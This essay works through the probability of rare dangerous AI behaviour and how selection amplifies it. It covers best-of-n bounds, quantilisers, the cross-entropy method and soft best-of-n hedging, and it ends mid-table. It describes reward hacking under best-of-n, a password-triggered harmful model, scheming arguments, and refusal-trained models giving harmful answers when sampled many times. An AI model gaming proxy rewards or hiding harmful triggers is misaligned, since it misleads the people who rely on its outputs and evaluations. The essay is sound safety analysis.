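# Whether Rare Dangerous Behaviour Stays Rare Under Optimisation and Search

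## The argument that danger is rare, and the probability behind it

High-dimensional probability is the study of random objects with many parts, such as a thousand coin flips, the molecules of a gas or the words of a long document. Its central finding is that these objects are far more predictable as wholes than their parts are. No one can reliably predict the next flip of a fair coin, but the share of heads in a long run is almost always close to one half, and the chance of a large deviation shrinks exponentially as the run gets longer.

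The reassuring argument that danger is rare assumes a system picked at random. If harmful possibilities make up a minute fraction of everything a system could do, a system picked at random will almost surely be harmless. Developers, however, train a model on text, reward it for answers that score well, discard versions that do badly, and often let the finished system search through many candidate answers before it gives one. These are all forms of selection, meaning any process that turns one probability distribution into another by favouring some outcomes. The distribution before any selection is the base distribution (or prior), and the rarity of danger under it may be a poor guide to the rarity of danger afterwards.

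### The argument in premises

Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Serious harm needs many separate things to line up.
2. Under a broad distribution over what a system might do, such a line-up is exponentially improbable, because each further thing that has to go a particular way multiplies the probability by another factor below one.
3. (Usually unstated.) What the system actually does is a random draw from that distribution.
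4. So the system is almost surely safe.

The argument that danger is rare has some merit, because harm requires several conditions to hold together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to identify a mechanism, explain how deployment lets the system have large effects, and show why the safeguards would fail to contain them. If the mechanism, the large effects and the safeguard failure each had a one in a hundred chance and were independent, the chance of all three would be one in a million. But they probably aren't independent. A system competent enough to find the mechanism is also more likely to get past the safeguards, so multiplying the three probabilities understates the risk.

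The claim about broad distributions resembles a formal result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). In the paper's model, an agent that acts without information about its surroundings is useless but benign. The argument's weak point is its assumption that real systems behave like random draws.

Comparing rarity with a stronger guarantee shows how much depends on that assumption. Let $G_S(\pi)$ be the score that a system maximises when it chooses a policy $\pi$ (a rule for acting), and let $G_H(\pi)$ be the score that people would want it to maximise. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* supposes that the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every available policy. Then the policy with the highest $G_S$ falls short of the best achievable $G_H$ by at most $2\varepsilon$, because the system can overrate its own choice by at most $\varepsilon$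 and underrate the best one by at most $\varepsilon$. This bound holds however hard the system searches, though it doesn't establish safety if $G_H$ itself leaves out something critical. If the two scores agree only on tested policies, there is no such bound, because optimisation may lead to untested ones.

A statement that danger has probability one in ten billion is much closer to the weaker guarantee. It covers nearly all possibilities, but it doesn't show whether the selection that follows will favour the few dangerous ones or avoid them.

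### A thousand coins

When 1,000 fair coins are tossed, the expected number of heads is 500 and the standard deviation is about 15.8. If "danger" means 600 heads or more, it begins 6.3 standard deviations above the average.

Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, puts a ceiling on the chance of such an excess. If $S_n$ is the number of heads in $n$ independent fair tosses, then for any $t>0$

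$$P\left(S_n - \tfrac{n}{2} \ge t\right) \le e^{-2t^2/n}.$$

With $n=1000$ and $t=100$, the right-hand side is $e^{-20}$, or about 2 in a billion. Adding up the exact binomial probabilities gives about 0.14 in a billion. The inequality therefore overstates the probability by a factor of 15 here, which is acceptable for such a simple formula. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), a textbook, gives the general version for any independent variables that stay within fixed limits.

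The proof of the exponential bound relies on the coins being independent. If $y_i$ is $+\tfrac12$ for a head and $-\tfrac12$ for a tail, danger means $\sum y_i \ge 100$. For any positive number $\theta$, this is the same event as $e^{\theta \sum y_i} \ge e^{100\theta}$. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches $k$ times its average at most $1/k$ of the time) then bounds its probability by $e^{-100\theta}$ times the average of $e^{\theta\sum y_i}$. Because the coins are independent, that average is a product of 1,000 averages, each at most $e^{\theta^2/8}$. The bound becomes $e^{-100\theta + 1000\theta^2/8}$, which is smallest at $\theta = 0.4$, where it equals $e^{-20}$.

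Numbers like 1 in 7.3 billion are awkward to compare, so it helps to take logarithms. The *bits of rarity* of an event with probability $p$ are $\log_2(1/p)$. An event with a chance of one in a thousand has about 10 bits, and at least 600 heads in 1,000 has 32.8, call it 33. That is about as surprising as naming 33 particular coins in advance and seeing all of them land heads. For a fixed excess over one half, the bits grow roughly in proportion to the number of coins:

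| Fair coins | Chance of at least 60% heads | Bits of rarity | Hoeffding's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 35 | 5.1 | 1 in 7.4 |
| 250 | 1 in 1,060 | 10.1 | 1 in 148 |
| 500 | 1 in 220,000 | 17.7 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 7.3 billion | 32.8 | 1 in 485 million |

Dangerous behaviour can be rare and still take a huge number of forms. Suppose sequences of 1000 coin flips with at least 600 heads represent dangerous behaviour. Of the $2^{1000}$ equally likely sequences, about $2^{967}$ are dangerous, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. They are hard to hit by chance only because the harmless sequences outnumber them so heavily.

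The coins are the simplest case of *concentration of measure*. *Concentration of Measure Techniques and Applications* (2015) credits Michel Talagrand, who did much to extend such bounds beyond simple sums, with roughly this description: a quantity that depends smoothly on many independent variables, but not too much on any one of them, is close to constant. The same work shows that the result can still hold when the variables are weakly correlated.

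Strong correlations undermine the concentration argument. Suppose one in a thousand of a mint's batches contains coins that land heads 60% of the time, and all 1,000 coins come from one batch of unknown quality. The chance of at least 600 heads is then about 1 in 2,000, or 11 bits, compared with 33 bits when the coins are known to be fair. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the bad batch, which the exponential bound for fair coins does not cover. Concentration also fails when the outcome depends on a single variable. If one switch decides whether a machine runs safely or explodes, the number of other parts makes no difference. Anyone who uses concentration to argue that an AI system is safe therefore has to justify treating the conditions that must coincide as independent, as well as count them.

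### Likely and typical

In a high-dimensional distribution, even the single most probable outcome can be one that almost never happens.

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and is flipped 1,000 times, the most likely sequence is all heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. That sequence has probability $0.9^{1000}$, or about $1.7\times10^{-46}$. Any particular sequence with 900 heads and 100 tails is less likely by a factor of $9^{100}$, or about $2.7\times10^{95}$. But there are about $6\times10^{139}$ sequences with exactly 900 heads and only one with 1,000. Multiplying the number of sequences by the probability of each gives about a 4% chance of exactly 900 heads. Well over 99% of runs have between 870 and 930 heads.

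In a case study for the statistical software project Stan, Bob Carpenter (2017) simulated a smaller version a million times, with 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. The most heads in any run was 96.

Information theorists capture this with the *typical set*, the collection of outcomes that each have about average log-probability and that together hold nearly all of the probability. Formally, a sequence $x$ of $n$ flips is typical, to within a tolerance $\epsilon$, if

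$$\left| -\tfrac{1}{n}\log_2 p(x) - H \right| \le \epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log_2 p$ for a single flip. For the 90% coin $H$ is 0.469 bits. A sequence with 900 heads matches it exactly. The all-heads sequence comes out at 0.152 bits per flip and misses by a wide margin, on the side of being too probable. There are roughly $2^{469}$ typical sequences, a vanishing share of the $2^{1000}$ possible ones, and between them they account for almost every run that anyone will ever see.

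Continuous distributions behave the same way. Consider a point in 10,000 dimensions whose coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The probability density is highest at the origin, where it is $e^{5000}$ times higher than at distance 100. Yet almost every such point lies between 97 and 103 from the origin, because its squared distance is a sum of 10,000 independent terms that average 1, and so stays close to 10,000. There is far more volume around distance 100 than near the origin, which outweighs the lower density. A contributor to *Concentration of measure and typical sets*, a discussion on Stan's user forum, pointed out that the shell containing most of the points keeps about the same width as dimensions are added, while its radius grows.

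This affects sampling algorithms in practice. The blog post *HMC fails when you initialize at the mode* (2024) tested one on this same 10,000-dimensional Gaussian. With a fixed step size and a random starting point, the algorithm's 4,000 draws carried as much information as about 2,000 independent draws. That fell to about 20 when it started at the densest point with the same step size. A similar problem arises with language models, since a search for the likeliest text may return something quite unlike what the model ordinarily writes.

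Dangerous outcomes can't in general be defined as those outside the typical set. With 1,000 fair coin flips, every sequence has the same probability, $2^{-1000}$, so every sequence is typical by the formal definition, including all $2^{967}$ of the dangerous ones. Getting at least 600 heads is rare because the number of heads concentrates around 500. *StressDream* (2026), a paper on steering video models to test robot policies, makes the corresponding point that likelihood alone doesn't characterise a typical sample of Gaussian noise, whose various statistics should also be near their expected values. In a comment under *HMC fails when you initialize at the mode*, the statistician Andrew Gelman complains that loose talk of typical sets causes confusion, and notes that in ten dimensions the formal 99% typical set of a Gaussian still contains the densest point. For safety, the useful quantity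 is the probability of the *dangerous set*, meaning the outcomes that would cause serious harm.

### What varies at random

That probability depends on the base distribution, and for AI the usual starting point is a base model. A *base model* is a language model that a developer has trained only to predict text, before any further training to make it helpful or safe. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, treats a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on those before it:

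$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

The function that turns the network's internal scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero. So without a filter, every passage that the vocabulary can spell has some chance of appearing, and dangerous passages can be rare but not impossible.

How rare a dangerous output is depends heavily on the base distribution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a particular 100-token passage has about 1,660 bits of rarity if each token is drawn uniformly at random, but only 200 bits if a trained model gives each successive token a probability of one in four. Producing some fraudulent email is less rare than producing a particular one, because a huge number of different passages would serve. An argument that assumes random typing is therefore almost no evidence about how rare dangerous outputs are from a trained model.

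A claim that danger is rare also depends on what the distribution ranges over. This could be the outputs that a given model produces for a given request, the inputs that people send it, the plans (sequences of actions) open to it, or the different models that a training process might have produced. Rarity in one of these doesn't imply rarity in another.

Harmful behaviour can be rare across inputs or rare among a model's answers to any one input. A model that always does something harmful when a prompt contains a certain password, and otherwise behaves perfectly, is rarely harmful under almost any distribution of inputs. Another model might give a harmful answer once in a million times, whatever the request. At a million requests a day, it would produce one harmful answer a day on average.

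Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much an evaluation misses when it varies only the inputs. They put 313 harmful requests to five small, openly available models trained to refuse such requests, without trying to get around the refusals. When the models gave one answer per request, choosing the most likely token at every step, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Olmo-3-7B 0.3%. When the researchers instead sampled 10,000 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 17.9%. They also found that innocuous rewordings of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low probability for one wording is weak evidence about another.

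The counts call for some caution because another model judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would, through its errors alone, mark about 63% of requests as having drawn a harmful answer at least once. Even so, one harmful answer in 10,000 is only 13 bits of rarity, far less than the hundreds of bits one gets by treating each word of a harmful answer as an independent coincidence. A likely reason is that the words, like the coins from the bad batch, aren't independent. Once an answer begins by complying, the rest is likely to follow, so most of the improbability is in the start.

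Plans have the same structure. A random string of keystrokes or motor commands achieves nothing, good or bad, but a system that can plan chooses its later steps to fit its earlier ones. The relevant probability is that the system starts a harmful plan, which depends little on the plan's length.

With trained models, the probability distribution is over networks, which differ in their random starting values, the order of their training data, and therefore their final parameters. *Bayesian inference* (2024) points out that typical sets exist for distributions over large parameter spaces as well as over data, so the same mathematics applies. But a probability means something different in practice. Suppose one training run in a thousand yields a model that does harm on every request and the other 999 yield models that never do. Averaged over runs, the chance that an answer is harmful is one in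 a thousand, the same as if every run yielded a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand times. But a developer in the first situation has either a safe model or one that is always harmful, and deploying that model a million times doesn't bring its rate of harm any closer to the average. Counting arguments about scheming, the possibility that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, are also based on a distribution over trained models, though their conclusion is that danger is common.

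### From the base distribution to the deployed system

A deployed system has usually gone through several steps of selection from its base model, and many of those steps involve reinforcement learning. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts and receives a numerical score, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more probable. Each adjustment changes the distribution from which the next attempts are drawn, so a rare behaviour that scores well doesn't have to arise by the same small chance every time.

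Training almost never optimises exactly what the designers want. It optimises a *proxy reward*, a score that only approximates their preferences. Marklund and colleagues describe a common way to build one for language models, which is to collect people's choices between pairs of alternatives, fit a neural network that predicts those choices, and derive the reward from the network.

To say how far selection has moved a distribution, researchers use the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). If $P$ is the base distribution and $Q$ is the distribution after selection, it is

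$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

the average, over outcomes from the new distribution, of the log-ratio of new probability to old. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it comes in bits or nats according to whether the logarithm has base 2 or base $e$. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

Replacing each of 1,000 fair coins with one that lands heads 60% of the time produces a divergence of 0.029 bits per coin, or 29 bits in total. Nobody would notice the change in a handful of flips, but across all 1,000 coins it raises the chance of at least 600 heads from 1 in 7.3 billion to slightly more than half.

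The ratio between those two probabilities is the *amplification*, the number of times likelier the dangerous set $D$ has become:

$$A = \frac{Q(D)}{P(D)}.$$

For the swapped coins, $A$ is about 3.8 billion. It cannot exceed 7.3 billion, because no probability exceeds one, and this limit is higher the rarer the danger is at the start. Selection can also make danger rarer, with $A$ below one, which is the aim of safety training. But the coins became dangerous because something favoured heads, and a developer who rewards a system for a proxy may not know which outcomes the proxy favours. Whether rarity under the base distribution offers any protection therefore depends on how much selection can multiply a small probability.

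## Picking the best of many samples

The simplest form of selection draws several answers from a model and keeps some of them, without changing the model. A developer does this by discarding every answer that fails a test, and a system does it by writing a hundred candidate programs and submitting the one that passes the most checks. Every surviving answer comes from the base distribution, which limits how much selection can raise the probability of a dangerous one.

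### The ceiling

Let $P$ be the base distribution and $S$ the set of outcomes that pass some test. After selection, the probability of the dangerous set $D$ is

$$P(D \mid S) = \frac{P(D \cap S)}{P(S)} \le \frac{P(D)}{P(S)},$$

because an outcome that is both dangerous and selected can't be more probable than one that is merely dangerous. A filter that passes one answer in 100 can therefore make danger at most 100 times likelier, whatever it tests for. In bits, it removes at most 6.6 bits of rarity. The 33 bits that protect a thousand fair coins from landing at least 600 heads would fall to 26 at worst.

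*Best-of-n* means drawing $n$ samples and keeping the one with the highest score. The chosen sample can be dangerous only if at least one of the $n$ is. If each has probability $p$ of being dangerous, the chance of that is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is at most $np$, so best-of-n multiplies the probability by at most $n$. With 1,000 samples, the coins' probability of 1 in 7.3 billion rises to at most 1 in 7.3 million. Reaching even odds would take about 5 billion samples.

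That sounds safe only because the coins start with so many bits. Angell and colleagues studied harmful answers that a model may give once in 10,000 attempts. Picking the best of 1,000 samples could raise the chance of such an answer to 9.5%.

Researchers usually describe the effect of best-of-n by its KL divergence from the base distribution, which has a simple formula. Suppose no two answers have the same score, and let $u$ be an answer's percentile, as a fraction between 0 and 1. Under the base distribution, $u$ is uniform. The best of $n$ falls below $u$ only if all $n$ samples do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $nu^{n-1}$. Then

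$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=1000$, the divergence is 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits. This is the average log-ratio. The largest log-ratio, at the very top of the ranking, is $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, and is the relevant figure for rare events.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, showed that the formula is exact if the scores are continuous and each answer has a different score. With ties, or a finite set of answers, it is only an upper bound, though many earlier papers had treated it as exact.

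The same paper limits how far the score itself can rise. If the score's tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, selection with divergence $D$ (in nats) can raise the average score by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$. For the coins, with the number of heads as the score, $\sigma$ is 15.8 and best-of-1,000 can add at most 54 heads. It actually adds about 51. So the typical winner has around 551 heads, nowhere near 600, even though the chance of 600 has gone up a thousandfold. (Heavy-tailed scores, whose extreme values are much more common, escape this limit.)

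### What decides whether selection reaches the ceiling

By Bayes' rule, the amplification from a filter is

$$A = \frac{P(S \mid D)}{P(S)},$$

the chance that a dangerous outcome passes, divided by the chance that any outcome does. If dangerous outcomes pass as often as the rest, selection leaves the risk where it was. The ceiling of $1/P(S)$ applies only if every dangerous outcome passes. For best-of-n, the amplification is $n$ times the chance that a dangerous sample outscores $n-1$ ordinary ones.

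In the coin example, suppose the score combines the number of heads with independent noise, both approximately normal, and has a correlation of 0.5 with the number of heads. A run that just reaches 600 heads is 6.3 standard deviations above the average, so its score is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average score. The best of 999 ordinary runs also scores about 3.2 standard deviations above average. The dangerous run therefore has the highest score roughly half the time, and the amplification is about 500.

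| Score used to pick the best of 1,000 runs | Amplification | Chance that the winner has at least 600 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the number of heads | 1 | 1 in 7.3 billion |
| Correlation 0.25 | about 56 | 1 in 130 million |
| Correlation 0.5 | about 500 | 1 in 15 million |
| The number of heads itself | 1,000 | 1 in 7.3 million |
| Correlation −0.5 | less than a billionth | about 1 in $10^{19}$ |

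A mediocre correlation gets halfway to the ceiling because the dangerous runs are so extreme that, even after the correlation dilutes their 6.3 standard deviations, they can compete with the best of a thousand ordinary runs. This depends on the correlation holding far out in the tail, which data on ordinary runs can't confirm. A score might be unrelated to danger among ordinary answers but still increase with it among exceptional ones.

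In the last row, selection lowers the risk by a far larger factor than it could ever raise it. Picking the best of $n$ samples can multiply the risk by at most $n$, but there is no comparable limit on the reduction. If the score were the number of tails, the winner could have at least 600 heads only if all 1,000 runs did. A developer who scores answers for harmlessness is relying on this reduction. Scoring for success at a task is more worrying, because dangerous plans may score unusually well.

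### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used the ceiling to design an agent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced her proposal and described the problem it addresses. An expected utility maximiser, the standard model of an ideal agent, takes whichever action has the highest expected score. If its task is to make money on the stock market and its score leaves out market crashes, it has no reason to avoid causing one.

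Taylor's alternative, the *quantiliser*, ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. The base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. With this base distribution and $q=0.01$, the agent picks from the highest-scoring 1% of what a person might do.

Let $c(a)\ge 0$ be the cost of action $a$, meaning whatever harm the score fails to count. Nobody needs to know what $c$ is. The quantiliser gives each action in the top fraction a probability of $P(a)/q$ and gives the others zero, apart from a partial share for any action that straddles the cut-off. So $Q(a)\le P(a)/q$ for every action, and

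$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,c(a).$$

A 0.1-quantiliser's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantiliser's is at most 100 times. If the cost $c$ is 1 for dangerous actions and 0 for the rest, this is the same as the earlier conditioning bound.

Taylor also showed that no other way of choosing that satisfies the cost bound for every possible $c$ has a higher expected score than a quantiliser. If a cost function is nonzero for only one action, the bound requires $Q(a)\le P(a)/q$ for that action. The bound must hold whichever action that is, so the cap applies to every action. The expected score is then highest when the top-scoring action gets as much probability as its cap allows, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to one, which is how a quantiliser assigns them.

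A participant in the online discussion *explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of the work, since keeping a policy close to a safe one is already common practice. They also recommend best-of-n as simpler and almost as good, and the arithmetic supports this. Best-of-1,000 satisfies the same cap as a quantiliser with $q=1/1000$, and its choice ranks on average 0.1% from the top, compared with 0.05% for the quantiliser.

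### Repeated rounds

A developer can also select from the results of an earlier selection. Suppose each round keeps the better half of the distribution and draws fresh samples from it. A round can double the chance of danger at most, which removes one bit of rarity. No single round looks drastic, but 33 rounds can multiply the chance by up to $2^{33}$, or about 8.6 billion, which is more than the 7.3 billion needed to make a dangerous run of coins certain.

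Fresh samples are essential. If someone generates 1,000 runs once and keeps halving that pool, only one run is left after about ten rounds, and the total amplification is at most a factor of 1,000. Going further requires new candidates that resemble the survivors, usually generated by a model fitted to them.

The *cross-entropy method* is a search procedure of this kind. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* describes the basic scheme as scoring a sample of candidate solutions, refocusing the distribution on a percentage of those with the highest scores, and repeating. For the coins, this means keeping the half of the runs with the most heads and tossing new coins whose bias matches the share of heads in that half. That half averages 512.6 heads, so the new coins land heads 51.26% of the time.

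That one round makes 600 heads about 125 times more likely, even though it only keeps the better half of the runs. After eight rounds, the average run has about 600 heads and the dangerous outcome has roughly even odds. The twofold ceiling on the increase per round doesn't hold because the new coins follow a pattern that the fitted model found in the surviving runs, rather than reproducing those runs. That pattern extends to runs more extreme than any of the survivors.

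The ceiling therefore applies to picking samples and doesn't automatically carry over to a model trained on the picks. If a developer trains a language model on its own best-of-n answers and the new model matches their distribution exactly, each round multiplies the probability of a behaviour by at most $n$, but the factor may be much larger if the new model generalises from those answers.

Noisy scores introduce another bias. The cross-entropy paper shows that refocusing on a top percentage then favours candidates with a high upper quantile rather than a high average. If one strategy earns 20 every time and another earns 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, the second averages only 10 but supplies all the top scores. This selection can therefore favour gambles even if the designers only wanted better average results. The paper offers a variant, Proportional CE, that optimises the average.

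### Many steps

The factors also multiply within a single task if the agent selects separately at each step. In the example of 1,000 coin flips, suppose each flip is a decision, the base distribution is a fair coin, and the score counts heads. A quantiliser with $q=1/2$ that chooses among whole runs picks at random from the better half of them, so it can at most double the 1 in 7.3 billion chance. If it chooses flip by flip, the better half of its options is heads every time, so it is certain to get 1,000 heads.

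In general, a quantiliser that chooses separately at each of $T$ steps can make a particular sequence $(1/q)^T$ times more likely. With $q=0.1$ and ten steps, that factor is 10 billion, which is enough on its own to offset the coins' rarity.

Whether this matters depends on how harm builds up. In the flip-by-flip example, the expected number of heads only doubles, from 500 to 1,000. If each head did a fixed amount of harm, the original guarantee of $1/q$ would still hold, because it would hold at each step and the harms would add. It fails here because the danger comes from the combination of heads.

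Researchers use a thought experiment to show that individually safe actions can combine into a harmful sequence. A trading system decides each minute whether to buy or sell one share. A computer elsewhere records the choices as ones and zeros and, after a million of them, runs the resulting file as a program. Each order is ordinary on its own, and none is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, yet together they could encode a harmful program. Nobody expects this particular accident, but its possibility rules out a general proof that a sequence of safe steps is safe.

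One remedy is to quantilise over whole plans rather than steps, which makes the bound $1/q$ however long the plan is. But the agent has to rank complete plans before it starts, which is much harder than ranking the next move, and it needs a base distribution over plans that rarely leads to harm. MIRI acknowledged in its announcement that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games.

Later work tried to make the idea usable for agents that act over time. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) defined a quantilising agent for reinforcement learning in which the reward signal may be wrong. Someone has to set a threshold in advance for the lowest reward the agent will accept. The paper left open when an agent could adjust this threshold itself as it runs.

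Vanessa Kosoy studied finite *Markov decision processes*, in which an agent moves among a fixed set of states and the odds of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Here the unknown cost attaches to states rather than to whole histories. For a policy $\pi$, let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the share of time it spends in state $s$, with later times counting for less. If $\sigma$ is the base policy and $R$ the known reward, the best policy maximises

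$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim Z_\pi}[R(s)] - \eta\,\max_s \frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}.$$

The number $\eta$ sets how heavily the unknown cost weighs against the reward. The ratio compares time spent in each state, so it doesn't multiply with every step as the ratio for sequences does. An earlier result had covered only approximately optimal policies of this kind. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proved that a computer can find an exactly optimal one in polynomial time (time that grows only as a power of the problem's size).

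This solves the sequential problem if harm depends on individual states. In the trading example, harm depends on the whole record of orders, so the states would have to include that record. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible records of a million orders, so an algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states doesn't help.

### Reward hacking at inference time

Best-of-n causes problems well before anything catastrophic happens, because choosing the highest-scoring answer favours answers whose scores are too high. Auction theorists call this effect the *winner's curse*, since the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value most. As a system draws more answers, it becomes more likely to find one whose proxy reward is far too high.

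In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking in selection at inference time, when a finished model is answering requests. They compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which measures what people want from an answer. Reward hacking occurs when further selection keeps raising the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

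A simple example shows that the true reward can start to fall after only a few samples. Suppose the true reward equals the answer's proxy percentile up to the 95th, so an answer at the 80th percentile has a true reward of 0.8, and then falls linearly to zero at the 100th. The average true reward is 0.475 for a single sample and peaks at 0.72 for best-of-6. By best-of-31 it is slightly below the single-sample average, and at best-of-100 it is 0.19. The proxy matches the true reward for 95% of answers, but best-of-100 selects one of the other 5% more than 99% of the time.

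Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem states that, as selection gets stronger in best-of-n and similar methods, the average true reward either rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The theorem therefore allows for scores that never lead to reward hacking, although they present it as showing that hacking is inevitable.

The theorem is also too general as stated, because it covers any bounded and non-negative true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the bottom 90% of proxy scores, 0 for the next 9.9%, 1 again up to the 99.9999th percentile, and 0 above that. Under best-of-n, the average true reward is 0.90 for one sample, 0.05 for 50, 0.99 for 10,000 and almost zero for 10 million, so it has two turning points. A single turning point does follow for best-of-n if the true reward itself turns at most once as the proxy score increases. This assumption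 may often be reasonable, but a developer who has seen quality improve up to $n=10{,}000$ would be relying on it to predict what happens at larger $n$.

The researchers first used Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, to write 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt, and scored them with a proxy reward model. They then defined an artificial true reward that equalled the proxy reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where it fell as the proxy reward rose. As expected, the true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased.

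They then trained small proxy models to imitate a larger reward model, AlpacaRM, whose scores they treated as the true reward. The data contained 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Some proxies were trained on accurate preference labels and others on labels that were wrong 25% of the time. In the runs where hacking appeared, true reward again peaked and then declined. In some runs the proxy disagreed with AlpacaRM from the start, so any selection lowered the true reward. AlpacaRM is itself only a model of human preferences, so these results measure the proxies' errors against another model's scores, and people might disagree with both models.

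The proposed remedy is to *hedge*, by selecting less aggressively on the proxy reward. One way is to stop increasing $n$ at its best value. Another is soft best-of-n, which draws $n$ samples and picks sample $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its proxy reward. At $\lambda=0$ the choice is random, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proved that, as $n$ increases, the method's output distribution approaches the one with the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

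Khalaf and colleagues add a third method, best-of-Poisson, which draws $1+N$ samples, where $N$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, and keeps the best. It comes within 0.007 nats of the ideal trade-off when rewards are uniformly distributed, and it has only one setting to tune. None of these methods can exceed the ceiling on amplification. Soft best-of-n still picks one of $n$ samples, and the formula for best-of-Poisson limits its amplification to $\mu+1$, the average number of samples drawn.

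Their algorithm, HedgeTune, chooses the setting by using answers with both proxy and true scores to find the point where more selection stops helping. In the artificial test with disagreement on the top 5% of responses, a well-tuned soft best-of-n produced about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 samples.

HedgeTune doesn't address rare danger, because it maximises an average and needs examples of the true reward. If one answer in a billion is catastrophic, a calibration set of 60,000 will almost certainly contain none, so the algorithm can't take such answers into account. The average true reward may keep rising as the chance of catastrophe rises, just as the typical winner among the coins had a harmless 551 heads while the chance of 600 rose a thousandfold.

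### The case for limited selection, and its price

Quantilisers have an advantage against rare dangerous behaviour because their bound covers every cost function at once. It therefore holds even if nobody can say what the danger looks like, and it needs no examples of failure. As *explained simply quantilizers* describes, designers can also widen the top fraction for more safety or narrow it for better performance.

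But the guarantee only limits how much worse the agent can be than the base distribution. It is worth little unless the base risk is low and someone has good grounds for believing so, which is hard to establish for events too rare to show up in tests. The usual suggestion is a base distribution that imitates people. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) explains that this assumes the people who write the reward function may overlook some possible failures, but shouldn't overlook the mistakes they themselves often make. Carey argues that nobody can guarantee good performance without an assumption of this kind.

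Human behaviour may not supply a usable distribution. A very good model of a particular person might predict that person's next action almost with certainty, which leaves almost nothing to select from. If the model spreads its predictions more widely, some of that spread reflects its own uncertainty and may add actions that no person would take.

MIRI's announcement also noted that quantilisers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Suppose a typical business decision does great harm half the time and equally great good the other half, so the two cancel out under the base distribution. The bound allows a quantiliser to multiply the expected harm by up to $1/q$, but doesn't guarantee a matching increase in the good. With $q = 0.1$, an already large harm could grow tenfold. These difficulties help explain why *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the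 subject, calls the quantiliser more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

The same inequality also limits performance. If the base distribution completes a task with probability $s$, no quantiliser can complete it with probability above $s/q$. To succeed reliably, a quantiliser needs $q$ to be about $s$ or smaller, which raises its bound on danger to at least about $1/s$ times the base risk. For a task that people would complete by chance one time in a million, danger with a base probability of 1 in 7.3 billion could become as likely as 1 in 7,300. For a task that people would complete one time in 100 billion, the bound on the same danger exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing, so safety depends on whether the plans that succeed happen to be harmless.

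## Why success and danger can go together

Let $G$ be the set of plans that achieve some goal and $D$ the set of dangerous plans. Achieving the goal acts as a filter on plans, so the share of successful plans that are dangerous, $P(D\mid G)$, is $P(D)$ times the filter's amplification, $P(G\mid D)/P(G)$.

A tiny $P(D)$ doesn't guarantee that the share of successful plans that are dangerous is small if $P(G)$ is just as tiny. Suppose that 1,000 out of a trillion equally likely plans achieve a hard goal, and 900 of those also cause serious harm. Another 100 plans cause serious harm without achieving the goal. A plan drawn at random then has a one-in-a-billion chance of being dangerous, while a plan drawn from the successful ones has a 90% chance. The amplification is 900 million, close to the conditioning bound's maximum of a billion for a filter this strict.

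With the coins, suppose the goal requires some minimum number of heads, and danger still begins at 600:

| Heads the goal requires | Chance that a random run achieves it | Share of successful runs with at least 600 heads |
|---|---|---|
| 550 | 1 in 1,160 | 1 in 6.3 million |
| 580 | 1 in 4.3 million | 1 in 1,700 |
| 590 | 1 in 144 million | 1 in 51 |
| 600 | 1 in 7.3 billion | all |

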